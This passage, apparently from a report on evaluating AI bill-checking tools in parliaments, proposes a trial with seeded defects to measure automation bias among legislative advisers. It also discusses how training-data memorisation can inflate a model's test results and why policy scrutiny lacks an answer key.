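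Six parliaments could each supply 16 past bills that later needed correction, 96 in total. Staff would cut each bill to a self-contained extract of about 30 clauses, including the passage that needed correction, and add five defects. Before the trial, they would run the tool and choose the defects so that it missed three of the five in each extract.

Advisers would read a randomly chosen half of the extracts with AI flags and the other half without. Each parliament would provide four advisers, who would each read two extracts with flags and two without, in random order. Having each adviser read both ways prevents differences in ability between advisers from being mistaken for an effect of the tool. Every review would have the same four-hour limit, so that advisers who spent time on false alarms had less time for the rest of the extract, as they would at work. The reading would take 384 hours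 in total, or 16 hours per adviser.

Each arm would have 240 seeded defects, just over the 238 in the table, and also 144 defects that the tool missed. About 112 missed defects would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%, roughly the loss to expect from the experiments with Skitka's students and the NHS mammogram readers. Because the tool's misses are deliberately common in these extracts, researchers would have to report the two groups separately and adjust the overall catch rate to match the tool's ordinary performance.

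Lawyers from another parliament would then use written rules agreed in advance to judge whether each concern the advisers raised was valid and how serious it was. The concerns would be in a standard format, and the lawyers would not know which advisers had used the tool. Their judgements would reveal commission errors as well as missed defects, whereas the airport data lacked a usable count of false alarms.

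The original defects in the 96 bills would be too few to settle the question, but they would help check whether the seeded defects were realistic. If advisers caught most of the seeded defects and almost none of the original ones, the seeded defects were too easy to find. A third arm could test whether reading the whole text before opening the flags helps, but it would need 48 more extracts.

The parliaments should publish the method and results but keep secret any bills they plan to reuse in later tests. Litvak released the full set of errors planted in psychology papers, acknowledging that this made the set useless for further testing.

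### Models that already know the answer

Testing a language model on past bills can make it look better than it would be on new ones, because its training data may include the law that corrected the bill or news about the mistake. For example, a new model's training data could easily include articles about the Estonian gambling error, and the model could then flag the error from memory.

Seeded defects do not completely solve this. If the original Act was in the training data, a model might flag a clause only because it differs from the version it learned, and miss the same defect in an unfamiliar bill. Withdrawn drafts that were never published are safer tests. Researchers can also turn off the tool's web search and compare its results on bills published before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the older bills, memory is a likely reason.

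The same problem affects the baseline for unflagged concerns. A model trained on a committee's published reports may reproduce the committee's old concerns, which would understate how many the tool misses. Similarly, an adviser who remembers a famous mistake in a bill should not review that bill.

### Policy scrutiny has no answer key

These methods suit technical scrutiny. Nobody can seed a bad policy in the same way, because members disagree about which policies are bad, as with the £2,000 kennel fee.

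A parliament can still measure some parts of policy scrutiny. For the kennels bill, researchers could list the effects that owners, councils and animal charities expect, then count how many the committee examined. Members from different parties could judge whether the committee's questions were useful, without knowing which ones AI had suggested. The results should show where the members disagreed, because an average could hide the fact that one party found a question essential and another found it pointless.

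Some years later, researchers could also check whether small kennels had closed or carried on without a licence. This would test the committee's forecast, but not its political judgement about whether to accept that outcome. A committee might have predicted the closures correctly and still supported the fee because it wanted higher standards.
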